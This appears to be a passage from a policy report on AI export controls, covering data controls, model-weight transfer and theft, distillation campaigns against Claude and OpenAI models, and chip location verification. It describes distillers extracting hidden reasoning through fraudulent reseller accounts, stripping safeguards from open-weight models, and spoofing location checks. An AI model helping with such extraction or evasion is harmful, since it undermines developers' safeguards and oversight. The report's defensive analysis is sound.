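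Developers can also generate data at the destination by having a model write practice problems, computer code or conversations on the rented chips. Distilling another company's model can serve the same purpose. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could weaken controls on both data and computing power. However, while a model can rephrase and combine what it has learned, it can't provide reliable measurements from an experiment nobody has carried out.

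*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that training data should be central to export controls on military AI, because data shapes what a system does and the risks it creates. It also argues that controls should consider the people who make important decisions about the data. The argument for controlling data is more convincing for specialised military data than for general text. If an army has labelled thousands of submarine recordings, a foreign developer can't replace them by searching the web. A general ban on exporting text would burden many innocent users and delay a determined developer by only a few days.

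Controls on the organisation that holds the data work better than controls at the border. An American hospital or a Chinese car maker has staff, bank accounts and a reputation, so officials can audit it and punish it if it sells data illegally. This works only while few organisations have the data, because once someone publishes it, the authorities have to find every copy.

### Data scarce enough to contain

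*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts data partly by how easily its holder can keep others from using it. This is usually possible for a company's internal records and impossible for open government data, while training data varies.

A control on training data is most useful when the data is hard to produce, has few holders and teaches a model something it can't learn from other sources. Keeping data private isn't enough, because a developer may have a good substitute. A company can lock up its employees' emails, but a developer can use other emails to teach a model to write them. A developer can also usually train on someone else's fingerprints, even though a person whose fingerprints leak can't replace them.

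Data from self-driving cars is a good candidate for control. A developer can't download years of camera and radar recordings from Chinese roads, and it would need a large fleet to collect them. The Beijing list classifies such recordings as important data when they come from more than 100,000 vehicles, or cover more than a certain length of road in one province. A foreign company could still collect similar data in its own country, so the control protects knowledge of Chinese roads better than it protects the general ability to build a self-driving car.

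Researchers have more direct evidence for data on dangerous viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) discusses two biological AI models whose developers left some virus data out of training. ESM3, which designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, which works with genomes, was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

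Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting the genetic sequences of other such viruses, and at predicting which variants of the virus that causes Covid-19 could escape the immune system. This supports the view that the missing data matters. It also shows that leaving data out gives limited protection if the weights are public and the data is available, because someone else can add it later.

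Many virus sequences have been public for years, and a new law can't recall them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controls only on newly created data, sorted into five levels of risk. The lowest level, which would cover the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Scientists need laboratories and expertise to produce such data, so few people have it at first.

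For the two highest levels, scientists would work in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems that hold the data and let approved users run programs on it. A scientist would send a program to the data instead of taking the data to distant chips, as the four engineers did. Staff would check the results before releasing them. If the scientist trained a model on especially hazardous data, the weights would also have to stay in the system, since they could contain much of what the model had learned.

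The proposal depends on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are particularly valuable for training. That may be wrong, because some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. If those models improve enough, restricting the measurements will achieve less. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models would also be expensive, and under the proposal the US Congress would help pay for them.

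Other countries' rules matter as much as the technical safeguards. If one country restricts new virus data but a laboratory elsewhere publishes similar results, developers everywhere can use them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

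## Moving model weights, and copying a model through its outputs

The weights the four engineers brought home from Malaysia took up far less space than the training data they had taken there. Someone who can't get a model's weights may still be able to copy much of what the model does by asking it millions of questions.

### The size of the weights

The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has, meaning the individual numbers that make up its weights, and how many bits the developer uses to store each one:

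**size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

For a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits:

**1,000,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes**

Developers often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 halves the file size and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The table shows how long it takes to send the weights over a connection running steadily at full speed, and how many H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, are needed to hold them.

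| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | H100s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 25 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 |

Even at 100 megabits a second, the largest of these files would take less than two days to transfer. It would also fit on a portable drive.

### What the recipient still needs

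The weights are useless without software that performs the right calculations with them in the right order, but obtaining that software is rarely a serious obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that model designs are often public, and that working out an unpublished design can be much easier than training new weights.

Chips are harder to get. A trillion-parameter model needs four servers of eight H100s each at 16 bits per parameter, or two at 8 bits, with either setup leaving some memory for users' conversations. Greg Lui allegedly paid $281,000 a server. At that price, two would cost about $560,000, which a criminal group or a small military unit could afford.

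Serving the public takes far more chips. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model that uses all of its trillion parameters needs 2 trillion operations per token. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would need 2 × 10^24 operations a day. An H100 working at 8 bits and 40% of its peak speed can do about 6.8 × 10^19 a day, so the service would need around 29,000 of them. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model used one in 20, the service would need about 1,500 chips. A real service would also need spare chips for busy hours.

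Chip controls therefore limit how widely a company can use copied weights, but they do little to stop someone who needs the model for only a few tasks. This gap in the controls matters most for dangerous uses. A company that wants to replace an American chatbot across China needs thousands of chips, while someone looking for weaknesses in a power company's software may need only two servers.

### Transfers within a company

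A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor can generally still download the weights legally. The November 2026 rule may prevent the training run, but it doesn't make the weights a controlled item.

When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it worried that foreign companies could obtain model weights through their US subsidiaries. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a new warning sign for American cloud companies, which is a request from such a subsidiary to train an advanced model and hand over the weights. Both companies are in the United States, so the sale involves no border check, and the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent in minutes.

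American developers also move weights across borders, storing copies in foreign data centres so that nearby customers get quick answers. BIS accepted in 2025 that they might need to do this to stay competitive, but each extra location gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up any control over where they go, and a leak can have the same effect. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already saved and shared them.

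A developer can't remove a copy of its model from a disk in another country by deleting its own download page or changing the licence on future versions. The copy works without an internet connection, and the developer can't fix a dangerous fault in it as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, often with modest computing power.

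How much this matters for export controls depends on how good the published models are. In late 2024 Epoch AI put open models about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about three months. That estimate is now more than a year old, and it may understate the lag because developers can tune a model to score highly on well-known tests without making it equally useful for other work.

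Some open models are already strong in areas that worry governments. CAISSI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.3 had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The model was developed by Zhipu, a Chinese company that calls itself Z.ai abroad. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get around. An American licence requirement would not have contained GLM-5.3 once Zhipu had published it.

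### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, provides the standard scale for describing how well a developer protects its weights. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The attackers' typical team sizes and budgets show roughly how quickly protection gets harder from one level to the next.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
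|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

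RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and limiting how many employees can access them. It also recommends programmes to detect disloyal staff and security tests by outside specialists. A developer can go further by keeping the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them.

The size of the weights file helps the defender a little. A model's text answers take up very little space, so a developer can cap the total amount of data that leaves the machines holding the weights. A cap of 10 megabits a second would increase the time needed to copy 2 terabytes from 4.4 hours to 18.5 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it used such a cap, and that moving or using the weights in sensitive ways required two people's approval.

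Anthropic said the standard it had adopted that month was meant to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated state operations. That corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not mean it has reached those levels itself. Both statements date from 2025, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

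If these descriptions are accurate, the developers' defences are weakest against the attackers that export controls mainly target. A state that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model has a strong reason to steal one. It would still have to run the model on whatever chips it had, but it would have avoided training, the most expensive part of the work.

### The American control on weights

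The January 2025 Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, 4E091, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, almost five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. About 32,000 H100s would take 90 days to perform that many operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed.

Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in 18 mostly allied countries and territories, provided their ultimate parent was also based in one of those places or in the United States. A companion foreign direct product rule would have extended the control to some weights that developers produced abroad.

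BIS gave two main reasons. It wanted developers to store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security conditions, because someone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It also wanted to slow the spread of each new generation of models, to give officials time to understand the risks and developers time to work on safeguards.

The rule exempted open-weight models, as BIS generally does with published material. It also placed no new restrictions on access through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive answers. A foreign company could therefore use an American model without a licence as long as the weights stayed where they were.

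BIS never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule removed both 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule, according to The National Law Review. Other export controls, such as those on military uses and listed companies, may still apply to particular transfers.

There was a reasonable case for the control. Few companies can train a model with 10^26 operations, so officials would have had only a handful of files and owners to watch. Without the control, the United States can forbid a company to ship a Chinese developer the chips needed for training, but no control aimed specifically at weights stops that company from selling the developer a finished model.

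Its weaknesses were harder to fix. Licensing doesn't stop theft, and developers already had strong commercial reasons to guard a file that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Because published weights were exempt, a developer would have needed a licence to send its model privately to a laboratory in India, but not to post it online for anyone to download, including users in China. BIS could answer that few companies would give away their best model to avoid a licence application, but that is less reassuring when foreign developers publish strong models for their own reasons.

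Basing the threshold on training operations was also a problem. A model can learn from another model's answers with far less computing power than the original needed, so it might fall below the threshold while having many of the same abilities.

The security conditions were probably the most useful part. Requiring developers to protect valuable weights to a certain level, both at home and abroad, would address theft more directly than licensing each transfer. It would not stop people from copying a model through its outputs.

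### How distillation works

Most large developers distill their own models, training smaller, cheaper versions on the answers of stronger ones. Companies are accused of wrongdoing when they do this with a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

Distillers collect more than a model's final answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude mark answers against a set of criteria so that the marks could serve as rewards.

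The most valuable material for copying a model is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A student model that sees only the solution to a difficult problem has to find the method itself, while the reasoning shows it the steps. Developers therefore often hide the full reasoning from customers.

When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also reported training several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

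The experiment supports the claim that distillation can save a great deal of work, at least in mathematics, but it also shows that the copy can remain worse than the original. A distilled model learns mainly from the kinds of question the distiller asked, without receiving the original's weights. It picks up the original's mistakes as well as its skills, and may do poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep protections against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because refusals are of little use to someone collecting expertise, so a distiller has good reason to discard them. But the distiller could train in its own safeguards.

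Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since copying at scale requires advanced chips. This is true of training the student model, but collecting the teacher model's answers takes the distiller hardly any computing power. The teacher runs on chips that the American developer or its cloud provider pays for, so the distiller is in effect using chips it could not have bought.

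### What developers reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic published its first detailed figures, accusing three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

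The numbers in Anthropic's next account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger. It was published in September and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven companies Anthropic accused and gives totals for four of them. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in its period.

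| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had recorded. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is about 850 exchanges per account in a single day, while the average account in February's figures had made fewer than 700 in total.

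Infobae reports that, besides collecting training data, Alibaba used Claude to build internal tools and research model design. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, which let them collect answers to real questions. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's replies and thought they came from its Kimi models. Anthropic says one of these customers appeared to have links to China's army and wanted help analysing surveillance video of a particular person.

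If each exchange averages roughly 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens, or 600 gigabytes of text. That is around 1% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, too little to replace the general text a model first learns from. But 151 million exchanges is nearly 200 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment with R1.

OpenAI described a much smaller campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026. It says the operators got OpenAI's models to reveal protected reasoning without breaking encryption or entering a database. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of one kind from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts and shut the campaign down by 28 July.

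OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but was not sure that all of them belonged together. Business Today suggests the material may have helped train Kimi K3. Moonshot released that model on 16 July, a week before the peak, so most of any material it obtained would have come too late to help train it.

### What the US government found

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China concluded that China extracts capabilities from American AI developers through "industrial-scale fraud". It treated this as part of a wider effort that also includes buying chips lawfully and smuggling them. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) highlights four bills, among them the Remote Access Security Act. All four concern chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing, and none deals directly with distillation.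 They could make it harder to train a copy of a model, but they would not protect the outputs used to train it.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, accusing six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. StepFun is on this list but not on Anthropic's. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it greatly reduced their development time and costs. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

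Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong.

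We also can't infer from the scale of the traffic how much it improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, as DeepSeek did with its own. Anthropic says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it competes with them and supports export controls, which is a reason to want better evidence than its word.

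### Replies from the accused companies

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said its training data came from the web, which already contained text written by other companies' AI. That answer covers R1 but not the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic accused it again in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

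Outsiders have little evidence for judging these denials. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February account with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and other records. Some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. The underlying logs are not public. IBTimes UK says the claims mainly concern breaches of service agreements and that no court has established them. Similar answers from two models don't prove copying either, since both may have learned from the same web pages.

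### How far account checks can help

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a restriction much like BIS's ultimate-parent test. Distillers get around it by buying access from resellers, who open accounts with false identities and stolen payment methods. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

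Stricter identity checks make each account more expensive to replace. Anthropic has tightened them in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which resellers often abused. But a reseller with a real company and bank account may still pass, as a front company passed a chip maker's checks.

Watching what accounts do is more promising, because collecting useful training data requires many similar questions. A single request for Claude to analyse a spreadsheet looks harmless, but tens of thousands of versions of it from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. The federal agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to compare records with other providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which is riskier because a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without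 knowing it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that newer defences cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. The main defence is a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to extract hidden reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic also limits how much persistent offenders can use Claude, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases within two hours.

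Even if the claim is accurate, a 90% cut would leave a campaign the size of Alibaba's with the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, about the combined total for the three companies in the February account. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, still more than the examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens, and distillers can still learn from ordinary answers.

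Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue because of the defences, and some software developers had to change how their products connect to Claude. The company estimates that the defences mistakenly block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean nearly 1,000 in every million. It expects distillers to adapt, and CNN Chile reports that the company had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to evade the new system.

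Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu switched from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to an older Claude model and another company's model after Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its results. In late October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, partly because Anthropic's models had become harder to copy. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK covered the report. If the report is right, Anthropic's improved defences moved much of the copying to a competitor. In that case, total copying would fall by as much as Anthropic's figures suggest only if every major provider, including the cloud companies that resell developers' models, had similar defences.

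## Checking where chips are after delivery

Unlike a file of model weights, a chip is a single object, and it needs a building with power and a network connection to be much use. Officials can therefore try to check that it is still where the buyer promised to keep it.

### Timing a chip's answer

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) describes how to estimate a chip's location from its response time. The method uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each advanced chip, and a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location.

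1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the answer took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so:

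**maximum distance in kilometres = response time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2**

If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. An answer from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and about 17 even by a radio link at the full speed of light. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

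A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that indirect routes and congestion also delay internet traffic. BIS therefore couldn't treat a 30-millisecond answer as evidence that a chip is in Shenzhen. It would have to require the owner to produce a quick answer, and it would have to investigate if none came.

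Short distances near China leave less room for error. Taipei is under 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in less than 2 milliseconds to rule out the chip being on the mainland.

The method also can't detect a chip until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). If a smuggler repacks a server in Taiwan and sends it straight to China, the first sign of trouble is that its chips never report from their declared address. Response time also doesn't show who is using a chip, so one in Johor would pass every test even if a company in Shenzhen were renting it.

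### Protecting the key and the landmarks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies theft of the chip's key as the main security problem. Someone with the key could use an ordinary computer in Johor to answer challenges meant for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, and the delay would reveal that the chip was not in Johor.

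*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker might extract the key with a laser microscope or a focused ion beam. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack on every chip, which could make the attack too expensive for large shipments.

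The landmarks also need protection, because an attacker who controls one could report false times. There must also be enough of them near the main data centres. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $25 to $125 a chip each year, very little for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Similar networks already exist for other purposes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used a commercial network of more than 1,300 servers in over 600 cities to check the advertised locations of ordinary internet servers by response time.

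Chips already in use are harder to bring into the system. Their owners would have to install new software, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to do so.

### Results of early tests

Researchers have shown a basic version of location checking working on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google as landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports more detailed results from attempts to confirm the locations of chips rented from cloud companies.

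Alpay and Alpay checked the location of a B200 using measuring devices around the world. Of the 169 that responded, they discarded one that gave a physically impossible result. Using the other 168, they placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100, with fewer devices nearby, within 270 kilometres. A cruder attempt with 30 reference points ruled out New York and Mumbai for a machine in Sofia, but could not rule out Reykjavik.

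These results show that ordinary internet connections can be good enough to tell a computer in Malaysia from one in China, provided there are landmarks nearby. They are weaker evidence that the method would catch a dishonest owner, because the devices timed the network connection of the computer that held the chip, not an answer signed by the chip itself. A decoy computer at the right address might have passed. Alpay and Alpay suggest tying the answer to physical features of the chip.

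Tee and Happel tested one way to do this that would also avoid relying on the key. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's results for many starting values. A landmark could later have the chip rerun the program from one of those values.

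On 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs. Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of several hundred thousand, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the results stay the same after a chip has been shipped or run at a different temperature. Speed is also a problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, more than the minimum delay between Shenzhen and Singapore.

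### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia's own location check began as optional software. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, data centres install it to monitor their chips, and it estimates the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips.

The tool, Fleet Intelligence, came out in December 2025. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports that it is mainly for managing data centres, and that customers don't have to share their chips' location with Nvidia or the US government by default. In early November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for cloud companies in South-East Asia that want to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*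 notes that the company had not said whether existing partners must use it too.

On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" everywhere outside the United States. These cloud companies, which specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use the tool to confirm their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when this starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

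The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to an Nvidia figure reported in TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is at most about half a percent of the tens of millions of chips that Nvidia says are in approved countries. A shell company that buys servers from a reseller and claims to need them for its own research might never have to install the tool.

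### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require these checks. The original bill, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

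In June its sponsor proposed adding a more flexible text to the annual defence bill. The text, by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, has these main provisions:

- The Commerce Department has a year to issue a final rule, after consulting the public and reporting to Congress.
- The rule must require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Timed responses qualify, but so do regular inspections and, under certain conditions, statements from an American company that controls the chips.
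- The department can set different requirements for different regions and companies, and can waive them if competition from foreign chips makes them too damaging.
- It may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information.
- Nothing in the text directs the department to require a kill switch, a lock that stops the chip working in certain places, or changes to hardware.

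Inspections can satisfy the requirement, so the text does not guarantee that any chip will report its own location. BIS would learn that a smuggled chip was missing and who had last been responsible for it, which would help an investigation, but the chip would keep working for its new owner.

By early November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for the past half century.

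### Objections to tracking chips

In July 2025, industry groups including the SIA asked Congress to study whether chip tracking was feasible before requiring it. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that the cost might be too high. Some critics also thought the 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because a major chip redesign takes two to three years. Transformer reports the counterargument that the chips already contain the necessary key, and that IAPS thought the work might take as little as six months. The June text partly addresses the critics' objection by allowing a year and not requiring hardware changes.

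Adding location verification can also introduce security flaws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the feature, argues that it would extend an existing identity check through a software update and add no new weakness to the hardware. The software could still have faults, which could affect every customer who installs it.

Nvidia's main worry was that foreign customers would lose trust in its chips and might buy from competitors such as Huawei. A response-time check shows only roughly where a chip is and does not expose the data it is processing. Customers may still dislike an American company or agency keeping a record of their equipment, especially if they suspect more intrusive demands will follow. But Nvidia can make this argument less credibly now that it itself requires tracking from foreign cloud companies.

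China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. Nvidia replied that its servers only receive data from the tool and can't send commands to the chip, and that its chips have "no kill switch", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Chinese officials are unlikely to take an American company's word for this. Their suspicion may cost Nvidia little revenue for now, since Eastland reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

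### Other ways to find missing chips

Each of the main alternatives would catch a different kind of diversion.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Servers missing from the declared site, and dummies if inspectors switch them on | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Requests to return a chip | Chips that have gone too far away to fetch in time | Small losses, unless BIS asks for many chips |
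| Serial-number register | One chip declared in two places, or found with the wrong owner | False entries that nobody checks |
| Reports of resale | An honest buyer's sale to a smuggler | Sales that the seller hides |
| Power use | Large stocks that never went into operation | A few missing servers |
| Whistleblower rewards | Schemes involving insiders, forged papers or hidden customers | Small groups in which nobody talks |

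Inspectors don't need to look at every server to discover a large diversion. If 10% of a site's chips are missing and inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

**1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%**

If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and check the identity of whoever shows them round, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as a law-firm assistant during an inspection. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can produce convincing fake pictures. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack.

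BIS could also name a few chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy. The disruption would be small, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a rate of about 0.45% a year. A smuggler might still fly a chip back in time, since Shenzhen is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the chip.

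Both kinds of check work better with a register of serial numbers and owners. BIS's export records show what exporters shipped over time, not what is at a site today. A register would need constant updating, because chips also move for innocent reasons. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Any chips Megaspeed had there would have had to move.

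CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require a notice for every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. Smugglers wouldn't file one, but investigators could trace a chip to its last honest owner and ask who bought it. Failing to give notice would also be an offence that prosecutors could prove without showing that the chip had reached China.

Power use is a rough test of whether declared chips are running. When busy, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, so a site with 10,000 should draw around 13. If it draws two, most of the chips are idle, missing or faked with dummy servers, which can fool an inspector but use no electricity. However, other equipment uses power too. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power use alone.

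Rewards could persuade people to share information that no instrument can detect, such as which customer is behind a front company. The Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected through their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. CNAS estimated that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which would make the reward at least $20 million. But an informant would get nothing for reporting a shell company that disappears without paying its fine.

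### Who would act on an alert

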